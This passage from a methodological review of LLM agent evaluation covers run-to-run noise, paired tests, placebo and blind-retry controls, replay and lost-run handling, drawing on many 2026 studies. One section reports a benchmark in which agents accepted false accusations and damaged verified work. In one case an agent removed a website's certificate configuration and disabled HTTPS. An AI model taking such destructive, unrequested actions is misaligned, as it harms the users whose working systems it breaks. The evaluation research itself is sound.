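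Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. The model should then always pick the most likely token, but rounding in parallel computations depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, and a tiny numerical difference can change which token the model picks. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B's scores in the R2E-Gym harness ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and the standard deviation in every configuration was at least as high as at the recommended temperature. Temperature zero can also change the agent's performance. DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

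Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens, and then one continued with a plan to search for a class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. However, early divergence doesn't explain how much outcomes vary. DeepSWE-preview's runs typically diverged at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, but its scores varied equally at both temperatures.

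Bjarnason and colleagues describe this variation with two measures from earlier work. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. The difference between the last two, 37.4 percentage points, is the share of tasks on which five attempts would include both a success and a failure.

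The same measures give the expected number of changed pairs. Averaged over tasks, 2q(1 − q) is twice the average of q minus twice the average of q². The average of q is pass@1. Since q² is the probability that two runs both succeed, its average is pass^2. So

disagreement between two runs = 2(pass@1 − pass^2)

In the invented example, pass@1 is 60%. Two runs both succeed on the 90 reliable tasks and on a quarter of the 60 uncertain ones, so pass^2 is 105/200, or 52.5%. Twice the difference between pass@1 and pass^2 is 15% of the 200 tasks, which matches the 30 changed pairs. If an agent solves a task c times in m runs, the estimated probability that two runs disagree on that task is 2c(m − c)/(m(m − 1)), the share of all pairs of its runs that disagree.

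The five-attempt figures put bounds on how often two identical runs disagree. If s = q(1 − q), five attempts give a mixed result with probability 5s(1 − s), and two runs disagree with probability 2s. Since s lies between 0 and 1/4, the disagreement must be between 40% and 53% of the gap between pass@5 and pass^5. That is 15–20% of tasks for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, and 11–14% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, where pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%. Two identical runs of DeepSWE-preview on the 500 tasks would show 75 to 100 changed pairs, about half of them apparent repairs.

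Some papers report only the standard deviation (SD) of the score over repeated runs. If the N tasks vary independently, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs is roughly 2 × N × SD², with the SD as a fraction. The median SD of 1.5 points gives about 22% for 500 tasks, but this figure is imprecise because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the SD.

### The identical-configuration control

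A team can measure the noise by running its baseline twice and comparing the two runs in a two-by-two table. The pairs whose outcomes differ show how many changes to expect from a prompt that has no effect.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, did this with agents that operate parts of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders. They ran 278 tasks twice with the same version of the harness and the same model endpoint. In Pixel mode, the agent sees only a screenshot and clicks on coordinates, whereas Browser-Use also gives it the page's structure. Four of the eight combinations they tested were:

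| Agent | Average success rate | Difference between the two runs (points) | Tasks with a changed outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Browser-Use | 95.1% | 1.1 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Browser-Use | 85.4% | 1.1 | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pixel | 77.0% | 0.0 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, Pixel | 52.5% | 0.0 | 17.3% |

GPT-5 mini solved 146 tasks in each of two runs, but in the second run it failed 24 tasks it had solved in the first and solved 24 it had failed. A paired test would have counted these changes as 24 regressions and 24 repairs, although the prompt did not cause them.

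Variation between runs of the same prompt can account for all of an apparent improvement. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) compared a baseline with six systems that check or resample a model's answers. On 60 arithmetic problems, all the improvement came from one problem. Sethi sent the original request for that problem several times at temperature zero and got different answers. Three of the systems never replaced an answer on the 60 problems, so their checks could not have caused any gain.

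Another way to measure noise is to compare total scores. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes running every baseline three times and using the standard deviation of the success rate as a noise floor. Three totals give only a rough estimate. If they follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. Counting changed pairs makes better use of the same runs. If 30 of 200 pairs change in a single repeat, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is about 11% to 21%. The totals are still worth comparing because a server problem can shift many tasks in one direction at once.

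Repeating both the baseline and the intervention can show whether the prompt changed anything, even if the net effect is zero. The calculation starts with the number of tasks whose outcomes differ between a baseline run and an intervention run, and subtracts the average of the same count for two baseline runs and for two intervention runs. The expected result is the sum of (q′ − q)² over the tasks, where q and q′ are a task's probabilities of success under the baseline and the intervention. Increases and decreases in probability both add to this sum.

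The excess is more sensitive to large effects on a few tasks than to small effects on many. If the paragraph turned six tasks that the agent never solved into tasks that it always solves, the team would expect 36 changed pairs between conditions instead of 30. If it raised the success rate on the 60 uncertain tasks from 50% to 60%, the agent would also solve six more tasks on average, but the excess would be only 0.6. A normal number of changed pairs therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit spread across many tasks.

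The control has to run in the same period as the test. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), a hosted model played a board game under the same configuration in two periods, and gave well-formed answers to 82.3% of questions in the first and 72.1% in the second. Matching runs by number doesn't help with such drift. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the provider offered no effective way to fix the random seed, so "repetition 2" in one condition shared no randomness with "repetition 2" in another. Alternating between baseline, control and intervention runs spreads any drift over all of them.

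If a model writes the prompt, the team should repeat that step as well as the evaluation, because testing one generated prompt shows whether that prompt works but gives much less evidence about the method that produced it. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) studied an agent that either submits a form or halts because of a defect. Repeating only the evaluation produced 70 changes in behaviour in one setting and 77 in another, while repeating the onboarding process that prepares the agent produced 123. The agents from three onboarding runs submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid forms.

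### Which tasks did the prompt repair?

A team may want to know which tasks were repaired as well as the net effect, for instance to use the prompt only where it helps. One run per condition isn't enough to identify these tasks. In the earlier example, where the prompt paragraph fixes six previously impossible tasks and has no other effect, the test would show 21 repairs on average. Six would be real and 15 would be noise, with nothing in the table to distinguish them.

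More runs can separate the changes that the prompt caused from those that happened by chance. The team could run each of the 21 tasks four more times in each condition. The six tasks that the paragraph really repaired would fail all four times without it and succeed all four times with it. A task that the agent solves half the time, with or without the paragraph, would show this pattern with probability 1 in 256. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If a task's success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the standard error of the measured difference is still about 34 points with four runs per condition, so a team looking for effects of this size needs more runs.

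Only the new runs should count in this check. The task is on the list because its original pair of runs showed a failure followed by a success, so including that pair would favour the prompt.

A similar bias arises when someone adds up the gains on all the tasks that improved and ignores the rest. Suppose the paragraph does nothing, and the team compares the average results of several runs per condition. For the 60 uncertain tasks, the sums would be:

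| Runs per task in each condition | Sum of the positive differences (tasks) | Sum of the negative differences (tasks) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +15.0 | −15.0 |
| 2 | +11.3 | −11.3 |
| 4 | +8.2 | −8.2 |
| 8 | +5.9 | −5.9 |

Even with eight runs per condition, a useless prompt seems to gain six tasks if the team counts only the tasks where it appeared to help. This false gain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The team can avoid it by using half of its runs to decide which tasks get the prompt and the other half to measure the gain on those tasks.

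Systems that send each query to the model most likely to answer it face the same problem. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares its gains with the flip rate between two identical runs, in which 221 of 4,116 answers (5.37%) changed. Its routing policy answered 5.78% more items correctly than the best single model, just above the flip rate. This comparison is stricter than necessary because most flips cancel in a net difference. It also rests on only two runs, and the paper notes that a temporary fault during one of them would inflate the measured flip rate.

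### Rerunning only the failures

Many teams test a fix only on the tasks that failed, because those are the ones they want to fix. Some of these tasks failed through bad luck and would succeed on a second attempt anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: when chance contributed to an extreme result, the next result tends to be closer to the average. (The term has nothing to do with tasks that break.)

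In the invented example, the 80 baseline failures consist of the 50 impossible tasks and about 30 of the uncertain ones. If the team reran these failures with nothing changed, about 15 would succeed. Adding those to the 120 original successes gives 135, which would raise the reported success rate from 60% to 67.5%. The higher figure is pass@2, the chance of at least one success in two attempts, and the agent's success rate on a single attempt is still 60%.

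*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares retries that include a record of the failure with a plain retry. The agent, built on gpt-5.4-mini, made six attempts at each of 75 real Python bugs and failed 181 times. It then retried every failure once with the original prompt and once with each of four records of what had gone wrong. The plain retry fixed 54 of the 181 failures, or 29.8%. The most successful record, which combined a lesson written by the model with a digest of the test output, fixed 72. Without the plain retry, all 72 fixes would have looked like benefits of memory. The apparent benefit over the plain retry was 9.9 percentage points, and none of the four records differed significantly from the plain retry after correction for multiple comparisons.

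Whether a failure was fixed depended heavily on the failure itself. Of the 181 failures, 63 were not fixed in any condition, 17 were fixed in all five, and the other 101 were fixed in some conditions but not others. These mixed results make it easy to find cases where any given record seems to have made the difference.

Selecting only successful runs has the opposite effect. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents pass work to one another, and repeated each three times under the same configuration. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A team that tried a new prompt only on tasks its agent had just solved could mistake failures like these for regressions caused by the prompt.

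### Replaying the steps before an intervention

Luan and colleagues studied failures in three multi-agent systems. They ran each system on 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. When they reran these failures from the start, the same failure recurred in 67.97% of attempts. Most of the other attempts failed in a different way. With up to three full reruns per failure, only 6.90% of the failed tasks succeeded. Asking the system to reflect on its previous answer, or adding feedback in the role of a critic, did no better, at 4.29% and 3.73%.

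A rerun may also succeed even though the original problem remains. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. It failed to find the weather records in both the original run and a rerun, but in the rerun it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted this.

Luan and colleagues therefore built SymTrace, a tool that repeats a run exactly up to a chosen step. It records the result of every call to the model or a tool. During the replay, it restarts the system, checks that each request matches the recorded one, and returns the stored result instead of making the call. At the chosen step it adds an instruction, and from there the system runs live.

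Fixed rules and a language model identified the step from symptoms such as a repeated action or an ignored error. Replaying to that step and adding an instruction that named the symptom and the evidence for it repaired 20.15% of the failures in a single attempt. Replaying to a random step and adding a general request to check the work repaired 3.73%, so replay alone does not account for the improvement.

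It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the instruction. The targeted method differed from the random one in both the step it replayed to and the text it added. None of the repair methods compared replayed to the suspicious step and continued without added text, which would have shown how often a fresh attempt from there succeeds. The full reruns weren't a pure control either, because their prompt included a note that an earlier attempt had failed or was uncertain.

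Replay removes only the randomness before the chosen step. When the systems resumed at the failing step without a repair instruction, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. The difference grew with the number of recorded steps, from about 10 points with two or three steps to 26 points with nine or more. Replay also doesn't repeat actions outside the system. For example, replaying a stored message that a record was created doesn't create the record again, so later steps may look for a record that isn't there.

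Replay is a good way to compare what happens with and without a warning that arrives partway through a run. It can't help in the same way with a new system prompt, which changes the first request and leaves no earlier steps to hold fixed.

### Tests that can show only repairs or only regressions

Some experiments leave half of the two-by-two table empty by design. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model then re-answered only the questions it had got wrong, after various kinds of reflection, and its new correct answers were added to its original score. As Renze and Guven note, the number of regressions is therefore always zero.

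In the simplest condition, the model was told only that its earlier answer was wrong. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.7%, repairing 41 of its 214 errors. Renze and Guven suggest that being told about the mistake may have made the model more careful, or led it to choose its second most likely answer. But with four or five options per question, picking answers at random would have repaired 43 to 53 of the 214. Random answers would sharply lower the score if the model also had to re-answer the 786 questions it got right.

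The significance test does not solve this, because it assumes that a useless change would produce as many regressions as repairs. When regressions are impossible, six repairs are enough for p < 0.05, and almost any second attempt at 214 questions will produce at least six.

Retrying only failures is reasonable if the deployed agent can detect them, for example from a failing test suite. Regressions then can't occur in deployment either, and the right comparison is with a plain retry, as in Ye and colleagues' study. Such a test can have too few failures to show a significant effect. Sethi points out that a method that changes only wrong answers can't produce more changed pairs than there are errors. One of his test sets had four errors, but significance required six changed pairs, so even a perfect method could not have reached significance.

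*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) can measure only regressions, because the agent's work starts out correct and leaves nothing to repair. In each of the benchmark's 365 tasks, a later message or file falsely blames that work for a problem. The agent cannot check the accusation, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. When the accusation in one task concerned a website's security certificate, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement, then removed the certificate's configuration anyway and took the site off HTTPS.

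Across 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent gave in to a false accusation and damaged its work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Every scored run starts from a correct state, so agents can only keep their work intact or make it worse. Many real complaints are justified, so these figures do not show whether agents are too willing to respond to complaints in general.

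Mao and colleagues tested a written rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work. With two models in four harnesses, the rule cut the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. However, the benchmark does not test justified complaints, which Mao and colleagues leave to future work, so an agent that ignored every complaint would score even better. The rule might also stop agents from fixing real faults when they cannot get the evidence, and the benchmark would not detect that.

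## What the baseline has to rule out

A paired test with enough runs can show that a change made a difference, but not which part of the change caused it. Even a small intervention changes several things at once. A mid-run warning adds text, interrupts the agent and may use up a step. A retry with advice gives the agent a second attempt as well as the advice. If the baseline has none of these, any of them could explain the result.

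The remedy is to add a third condition that keeps everything except the part in question. This condition helps a team learn why the prompt worked, which matters, for instance, if something shorter or cheaper might work equally well. Comparing the prompt with no prompt is enough if the team only has to decide whether to adopt it.

### Extra text of any kind

Adding text to a prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of the text's content. A placebo controls for this by adding text of the same length and format that is unrelated to the task.

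Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested four skill documents written by a model, covering data cleaning, database queries, statistical analysis and reporting. Each was paired with a placebo document about setting up office supplies, organised in the same style and within 1% of its length. Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks three times in each condition, and the majority result counted. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the placebo.

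Compared with no skill, the real skills repaired 19 of the 504 combinations of task and model and broke 23. The placebo, an irrelevant text about office supplies, repaired 14 and broke 21, so it changed almost as many outcomes as the real skills did. Run-to-run noise probably accounts for some of these changes. Without the placebo, a reader could easily attribute all 42 changes with the real skills to their advice.

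The placebo result also weakens one of Huang's explanations. On the data-cleaning tasks, the real skill lowered the number of passes from 72 to 64 out of 126. Huang suggests that the skill's general advice conflicted with the tasks, and describes an output that followed the skill's rules for missing values instead of the task's. But the office-supply placebo contained no rules for missing values and still lowered passes to 66. Conflicting advice may therefore explain much less of the loss than the example suggests.

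A placebo can also cause errors of its own. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model was less accurate when it read several candidate solutions to a problem before answering than when it solved the problem afresh. Solutions of similar length to unrelated problems reproduced much of this loss. However, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the unrelated solutions, so the model may have copied those answers.

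*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) built a different placebo by replacing a model's earlier replies with a neutral text, repeated until the word count matched. This gives the model nothing to copy, but long repetition is itself unusual. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes a shuffled placebo, in which each task gets the error information from a different task. Shuffling preserves the length and style and breaks only the match with the task. For a repository context file, though, another project's build commands could mislead the agent.

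Beating a placebo is therefore not enough to justify using a prompt. Huang's real skills did 0.6 points better than the office-supply text and 0.8 points worse than no skill, although neither difference was significant.

### Another attempt

When a method retries failed tasks, the control is a plain retry, also called a blind retry. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent with no memory of its earlier attempts solved 50% of questions when it could keep trying, up from 36%.

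Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, included blind retry among their baselines. Their system diagnoses a failed run, puts advice at the start of the next one, and can also send corrections while that run is under way. They tested it on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. The model Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks, and each method then had up to three retries per failed task:

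| Method | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All (123) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blind retry | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 (43.1%) |
| Outcome feedback | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 (39.0%) |
| Reflexion | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 (44.7%) |
| AgentTether, advice only | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 (60.2%) |
| AgentTether, advice and corrections | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 (69.1%) |

With outcome feedback, the agent saw the evaluator's assessment of its previous run. With Reflexion, it wrote its own reflection on what went wrong.

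AgentTether repaired 85 tasks, but blind retry repaired 53 without any diagnosis. In retail, blind retry left only three tasks for any other method to repair. AgentTether's advantage over blind retry was concentrated in banking, where it repaired more than twice as many tasks.

Outcome feedback repaired five fewer tasks than blind retry. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the feedback may direct the agent towards surface symptoms, but chance could also explain the difference. Even if blind retry had repaired every task that outcome feedback did, plus five more, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06.

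The outcome-feedback condition is still useful because AgentTether's diagnosis also draws on evidence from the evaluator, and the result suggests that the evaluator's assessment alone would not have produced the gain. Another version of AgentTether, which kept the advice, the memory of earlier repairs and the corrections but lacked one of the two detectors that locate the error, repaired 57 tasks, only four more than blind retry. This suggests that the quality of the diagnosis mattered and that advice and interruptions alone did little.

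Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of a retry using small code models. Each model had up to eight retries on the programming tasks it failed. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the results on 378 tasks were:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| First attempt only | 56.6% |
| Blind retry | 74.9% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% |
| Failed program and the test output | 68.8% |
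| Failed program, test output and a written diagnosis | 68.8% |

Retrying with test output appears to add 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it scored 6.1 points lower than blind retry. It also did no better than a bare notice of failure, so the harm seems to come from showing the model its own failed program. Verma found that 33–68% of retries where the model saw its failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of blind retries. Adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length is an unlikely cause.

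The penalty had almost disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model, and a larger model may benefit from a record of its failure. Ye and colleagues added a notice-only condition to their study of retries, in which the agent was told only that its previous attempt had failed and that its workspace had been restored. The notice made no significant difference. With gpt-5.4-mini, the agent fixed 12.2 percentage points more failures when given a transcript of the failed attempt than when given the notice (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 20.0). That was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons, and it came from an incomplete run, so it needs repeating.

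A blind retry is a useful control only if it can produce a different result. Verma initially had the models always choose the most likely token, and they returned the same program each time. The final experiment used a temperature of 0.8 for retries in every condition.

### More steps and tokens

Token use and price can vary widely for the same number of attempts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, blind retries used 63,000 output tokens in total, retries with test output 129,000, and retries with a written diagnosis 345,000. Blind retries performed best despite using the fewest tokens. In Ye and colleagues' study, a plain retry cost about 2.1 cents and one with a model-written lesson about 3.0 cents, so seven retries with lessons cost about as much as ten plain ones.

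AgentTether used 1.20 million tokens per task, compared with 1.38 million for blind retry. Part of the difference comes from AgentTether's success, since a task that succeeds needs no further retries. But extra computation during the retries can't explain its lead.

A method's measured advantage can also depend on how many attempts the budget allows. *DecompGym* (2026) had models design optimisation algorithms, and 119 of 972 first attempts failed. One retry after reflecting on the failure solved 94 of the 119, compared with 67 for a fresh attempt. After ten attempts, reflection had solved 970 of the 972 cases and fresh attempts 963. Reflection is therefore valuable with a budget of two attempts but makes little difference with ten. It makes sense to compare methods at the budget the deployed agent will have, and at one or two others.

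An apparently equal limit can affect one condition more than the other. Verma found and corrected a token limit that cut off outputs in one condition but not another, so the gap in scores reflected which outputs fit within the limit. Counting how many runs reach each limit in each condition reveals this problem. If an intervention adds steps, a baseline with the same number of extra steps shows how much the steps alone contribute.

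### The interruption itself

A well-timed warning has two possible sources of effect, the interruption and the choice of moment. To separate them, Vasudev and colleagues replaced their critic with simpler policies. The policies decided when to undo the last action of an agent built on Qwen-3-8B, on 100 HotPotQA questions:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| No intervention | 57.0% |
| Random, at 20% of steps | 48.3% |
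| Random, at 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| Random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |

Random interventions at the critic's rate lowered the score by 8 points, and the critic's own interventions lowered it by 6. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all. However, the critic beat random timing by only two questions in a hundred, and the same critic at the same threshold scored 54.7% over three seeds in the main experiment. If that figure is right, choosing the moment raised the score by 5.7 points over random timing and avoided most of the harm. The table is better evidence that random interruptions are harmful than that the critic's timing is useless.

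The late-only policy and the better of the two critic settings scored one point apart, which is again too small a difference to rank them. So a rule that requires no trained model may work as well as the critic on these questions.

A random policy can make as many interventions as the critic but at different times. If the critic intervenes mostly at the start of a run and the random policy spreads its interventions evenly, the critic will tend to interrupt earlier. A stricter control would copy the critic's schedule from one task to another. If the critic intervened at steps 1 and 4 on one question, the control would interrupt the agent at steps 1 and 4 on a different question. The overall timing would then be nearly the same, but unrelated to what the agent was doing.

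Vasudev and colleagues also removed the text from their interventions. When the system appended a warning, Qwen-3-8B scored 49.7% with the text and 52.0% without it, while GLM-4.7 scored 71.0% with it and 68.7% without. They infer that the warning distracts Qwen-3-8B and helps GLM-4.7. But as they describe it, appending a warning does not change the agent's action, so removing the text should leave an ordinary baseline run. Without the text, Qwen-3-8B scored five points below its baseline of 57.0%. Either the system changed something besides the text, or differences of this size arise by chance. In both cases, a 2.3-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of the text.

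### When the warning fires on only some tasks

Suppose the team in the invented example replaces its paragraph with a warning that fires on 60 of the 200 tasks. Ignoring noise, the agent now solves 24 of those 60 tasks instead of 18, and still solves 102 of the other 140. The total rises from 120 to 126, as before.

The effect over all tasks is 3 percentage points, and the effect where the warning fired is 6 out of 60, or 10 points. If the system has no influence on runs in which it stays silent, then

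effect over all tasks = share of tasks where it fires × effect where it fires

which here is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The effect over all tasks is what the team gains by switching the system on. The effect where it fires is a better guide to whether the warning itself is any good.

Comparing warned with unwarned tasks doesn't measure the warning's effect, because the warning fires when a run is going badly, and such runs would often fail anyway. In one example, the agent solves 40% of the tasks with a warning and 73% of those without one, so the warning seems to lower the solve rate by 33 percentage points even though it helps.

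The number of warnings is misleading for the same reason. In banking, adding corrections during the run repaired 13 tasks that AgentTether's advice alone did not, and broke 3 that the advice alone had repaired. The broken tasks averaged 29.3 interventions each, and the repaired ones 11.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated interventions can make an agent revise its plan when it should act. That is possible, but the system also has more occasions to intervene when a run is going badly, and only three tasks broke.

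A fairer baseline also runs the trigger, but records each warning without sending it. The two conditions are identical up to the first trigger, so the runs with at least one trigger are comparable, though they can differ after the first warning. In the main ToolPulse experiment, one detector fired 236 times across 140 runs when the agent received fixed guidance, and 1,124 times across 144 runs when it received advice from a second model. Success rates per warning would therefore give far more weight to runs in which the detector kept firing.

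*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) shows how a local improvement can leave an overall score almost unchanged. The benchmark tests agents in conversations with a simulated user, and the intervention changes the user's messages, not the agent's prompt. A checker flags messages with faults such as repetition, and a second model call rewrites them.

They applied this to 1,272 messages while keeping the preceding conversation fixed. The checker flagged 543 messages, and the rewriting changed 536 of them. A separate set of rules then counted the defects in each version. Of the 536 messages, 167 improved, 37 got worse and 332 had the same number of defects. The total fell from 335 defects to 197.

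When Gholami and colleagues generated whole conversations with and without the rewriting, the average quality score rose only from 0.862 to 0.871. They don't treat this as evidence that the rewriting works. More than half of the messages were never rewritten, which diluted the reduction in defects from 0.26 per rewritten message to 0.11 per message overall. The conversations also varied between runs because both sides were generated afresh.

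The defect counts may also overstate the improvement, because the rules overlap with what the checker looks for. In a blind comparison, human judgement favoured the rewritten message in 76 of 120 pairs. In the most common case, where the only fault was a formulaic sentence pattern, the rewritten version won 27 of 47 pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

### Would the agent have changed course anyway?

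A warning can appear effective because the agent changes its behaviour afterwards. Before building ToolPulse, Yang and colleagues ran a pilot on 30 Python bugs with two models. Three detectors looked for repeated behaviour, using tool names, the purpose of each action, or numerical features such as output length. When a detector fired, the agent received a message asking it to reconsider. The table gives the number of bugs fixed in one run per condition, with repairs and regressions in brackets:

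| Model | Baseline | Tool names | Purpose | Numerical features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 21 (2/2) | 22 (1/0) | 21 (2/2) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 19 | 18 (1/2) | 18 (0/1) | 17 (0/2) |

The six comparisons contain 6 repairs and 9 regressions, so they show no sign of a general gain in success. Token use was lower in all six, but every 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. The clearest savings were in one subset, the ten hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where all three intervals were below zero. Because this subset was one of six combinations of model and difficulty, the result needs to be confirmed on new tasks.

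Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on the baseline runs to see where messages would have appeared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated an identical call three times in its baseline runs, and each time it moved on at the next step without a message. With messages, it moved on immediately in 58% to 89% of cases, depending on the detector. The counts are too small to show that the messages did harm, but without the baseline check, 89% would have looked like a success. The pilot led Yang and colleagues to wait for three identical calls instead of two before intervening.

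Their main experiment covered 90 tasks and three models. Agents made what a judge model considered a substantive correction after 62% to 91% of justified warnings, depending on which of three longer-lasting problems they had. These figures come only from runs with assistance, so they don't show how many corrections the warnings caused. The number of bugs fixed hardly changed. Agents fixed 101 in 270 baseline attempts and between 99 and 105 with the four kinds of assistance.

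### Changes in the background

Results can differ between conditions for reasons unrelated to the prompt change. The provider may update the model without notice, a website may change its layout between two runs, or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a customer can send in a given time) may delay one condition until its runs time out.

Reusing old baseline runs leaves more time for something other than the prompt to change. Yang and colleagues' main experiment reused 60 baseline runs from the pilot. The model versions and tools were the same, but a change in how a provider served the models could still have affected the comparison. When Ye and colleagues added their notice-only condition, they reran the plain retry and transcript conditions in the same session instead of using the earlier results.

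Interleaving the conditions helps here for the same reason it helps with the identical-configuration control. Varying which condition goes first is also worthwhile, and Ye and colleagues rotated the order by task and repetition. Interleaving can't remove every imbalance, because an intervention that makes more requests may still hit a rate limit more often.

Replaying stored responses from websites and other outside services keeps the environment fixed. Gholami and colleagues used stored tool responses where they had them and simulated the rest with a model. But an intervention may lead the agent to make requests that have no stored response, so one condition may receive more simulated responses than the other.

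The team needs to decide how to handle lost runs before it sees any results. If a server fault ended ten baseline runs in the invented example and the team scored them as failures, the baseline would lose about six successes at a 60% success rate. That would be enough to produce the whole apparent gain from 120 to 126.

Excluding too many runs can also inflate a gain. Ye and colleagues counted every failure that the agent caused, including timeouts and exhausted budgets, and treated only provider or harness errors as missing. The transcript made prompts longer, so 11 retries with a transcript reached the input limit, compared with 6 plain retries. Dropping those retries would have raised the transcript's apparent gain from 9.4 to 13.3 points. Ye and colleagues don't count the larger figure as evidence for the transcript, because the exclusion favours the condition that hit the limit more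 often.

If an outside fault destroys one run of a pair, repeating both runs is safer than replacing only the lost one days later. The rule for repeats should also cap their number and cover faults that produce a normal-looking score. The faults Verma caught before the final analysis included scored results for a model that had not been available.

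## Where the variance comes from and how pairing reduces it

In a paired test, the amount that chance alone could move the net effect depends on how closely the two outcomes for each task agree. If the agent mostly solves the same tasks with and without the prompt, the difference between the two success rates can be more precise than either rate.

### The difference on each task

A successful run scores 1 and a failed run scores 0. For each task, A is the score of the baseline run, B is the score of the intervention run, and D = B − A. D is 1 for a repair, −1 for a regression, and 0 when both runs have the same outcome. The net effect is the average of D over all tasks.

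The variance of D is the average squared distance of D from its mean (the square of the standard deviation). D's distance from its mean is B's distance from its mean minus A's distance from its mean. Squaring this and averaging over the tasks gives

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the distances of A and B from their means. It is positive when the agent tends to solve the same tasks with and without the prompt. If the two conditions used separate sets of tasks, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add.

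With one run per condition, the counts are enough to work out the standard error. D² is 1 for every changed pair and 0 otherwise, so its average is (repairs + regressions)/N. Subtracting the squared mean of D gives the variance. Dividing by N and taking the square root gives

standard error = √(repairs + regressions − (repairs − regressions)²/N) / N

The invented example has 18 repairs and 12 regressions on 200 tasks, so the standard error is √(30 − 36/200)/200, or 2.7 percentage points. If we ignored the pairing and added the per-task variances under the two prompts, it would be √((0.240 + 0.233)/200), or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the three-point gain runs from about −2.4 to +8.4 points with pairing, and from −6.5 to +12.5 without it.

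The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the outcomes correlate. Here are the three ways of getting from 120 to 126 solved tasks again:

| Repairs | Regressions | Correlation of A and B | Standard error (points) | Ignoring the pairing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 12 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 46 | 40 | 0.09 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between different frontier models' scores on the same questions. Scores from one model with two prompts should usually correlate at least as strongly, but run-to-run noise limits how high the correlation can be. In the earlier example (90 tasks always solved, 50 never solved and 60 solved half the time), even two identical baseline runs would have a correlation of only 0.69.

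### Two kinds of noise

The net effect has task-sampling noise as well as run-to-run noise. If the team picked a different 200 tasks, the result would differ, because the prompt helps some tasks more than others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separated the two using the law of total variance. This law splits the variance of any score into the variance of the tasks' true averages and the average variance within a task. If q and q′ are a task's success probabilities without and with the prompt, the true effect on that task is δ = q′ − q, and

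Var(D) = Var(δ) + average of q(1 − q) + average of q′(1 − q′)

The first term is task-sampling noise, and the other two are run-to-run noise. Pairing cancels differences in difficulty between tasks, so the first term depends only on how much the prompt's effect varies from task to task. If a prompt raised every task's success probability by exactly three percentage points, Var(δ) would be zero.

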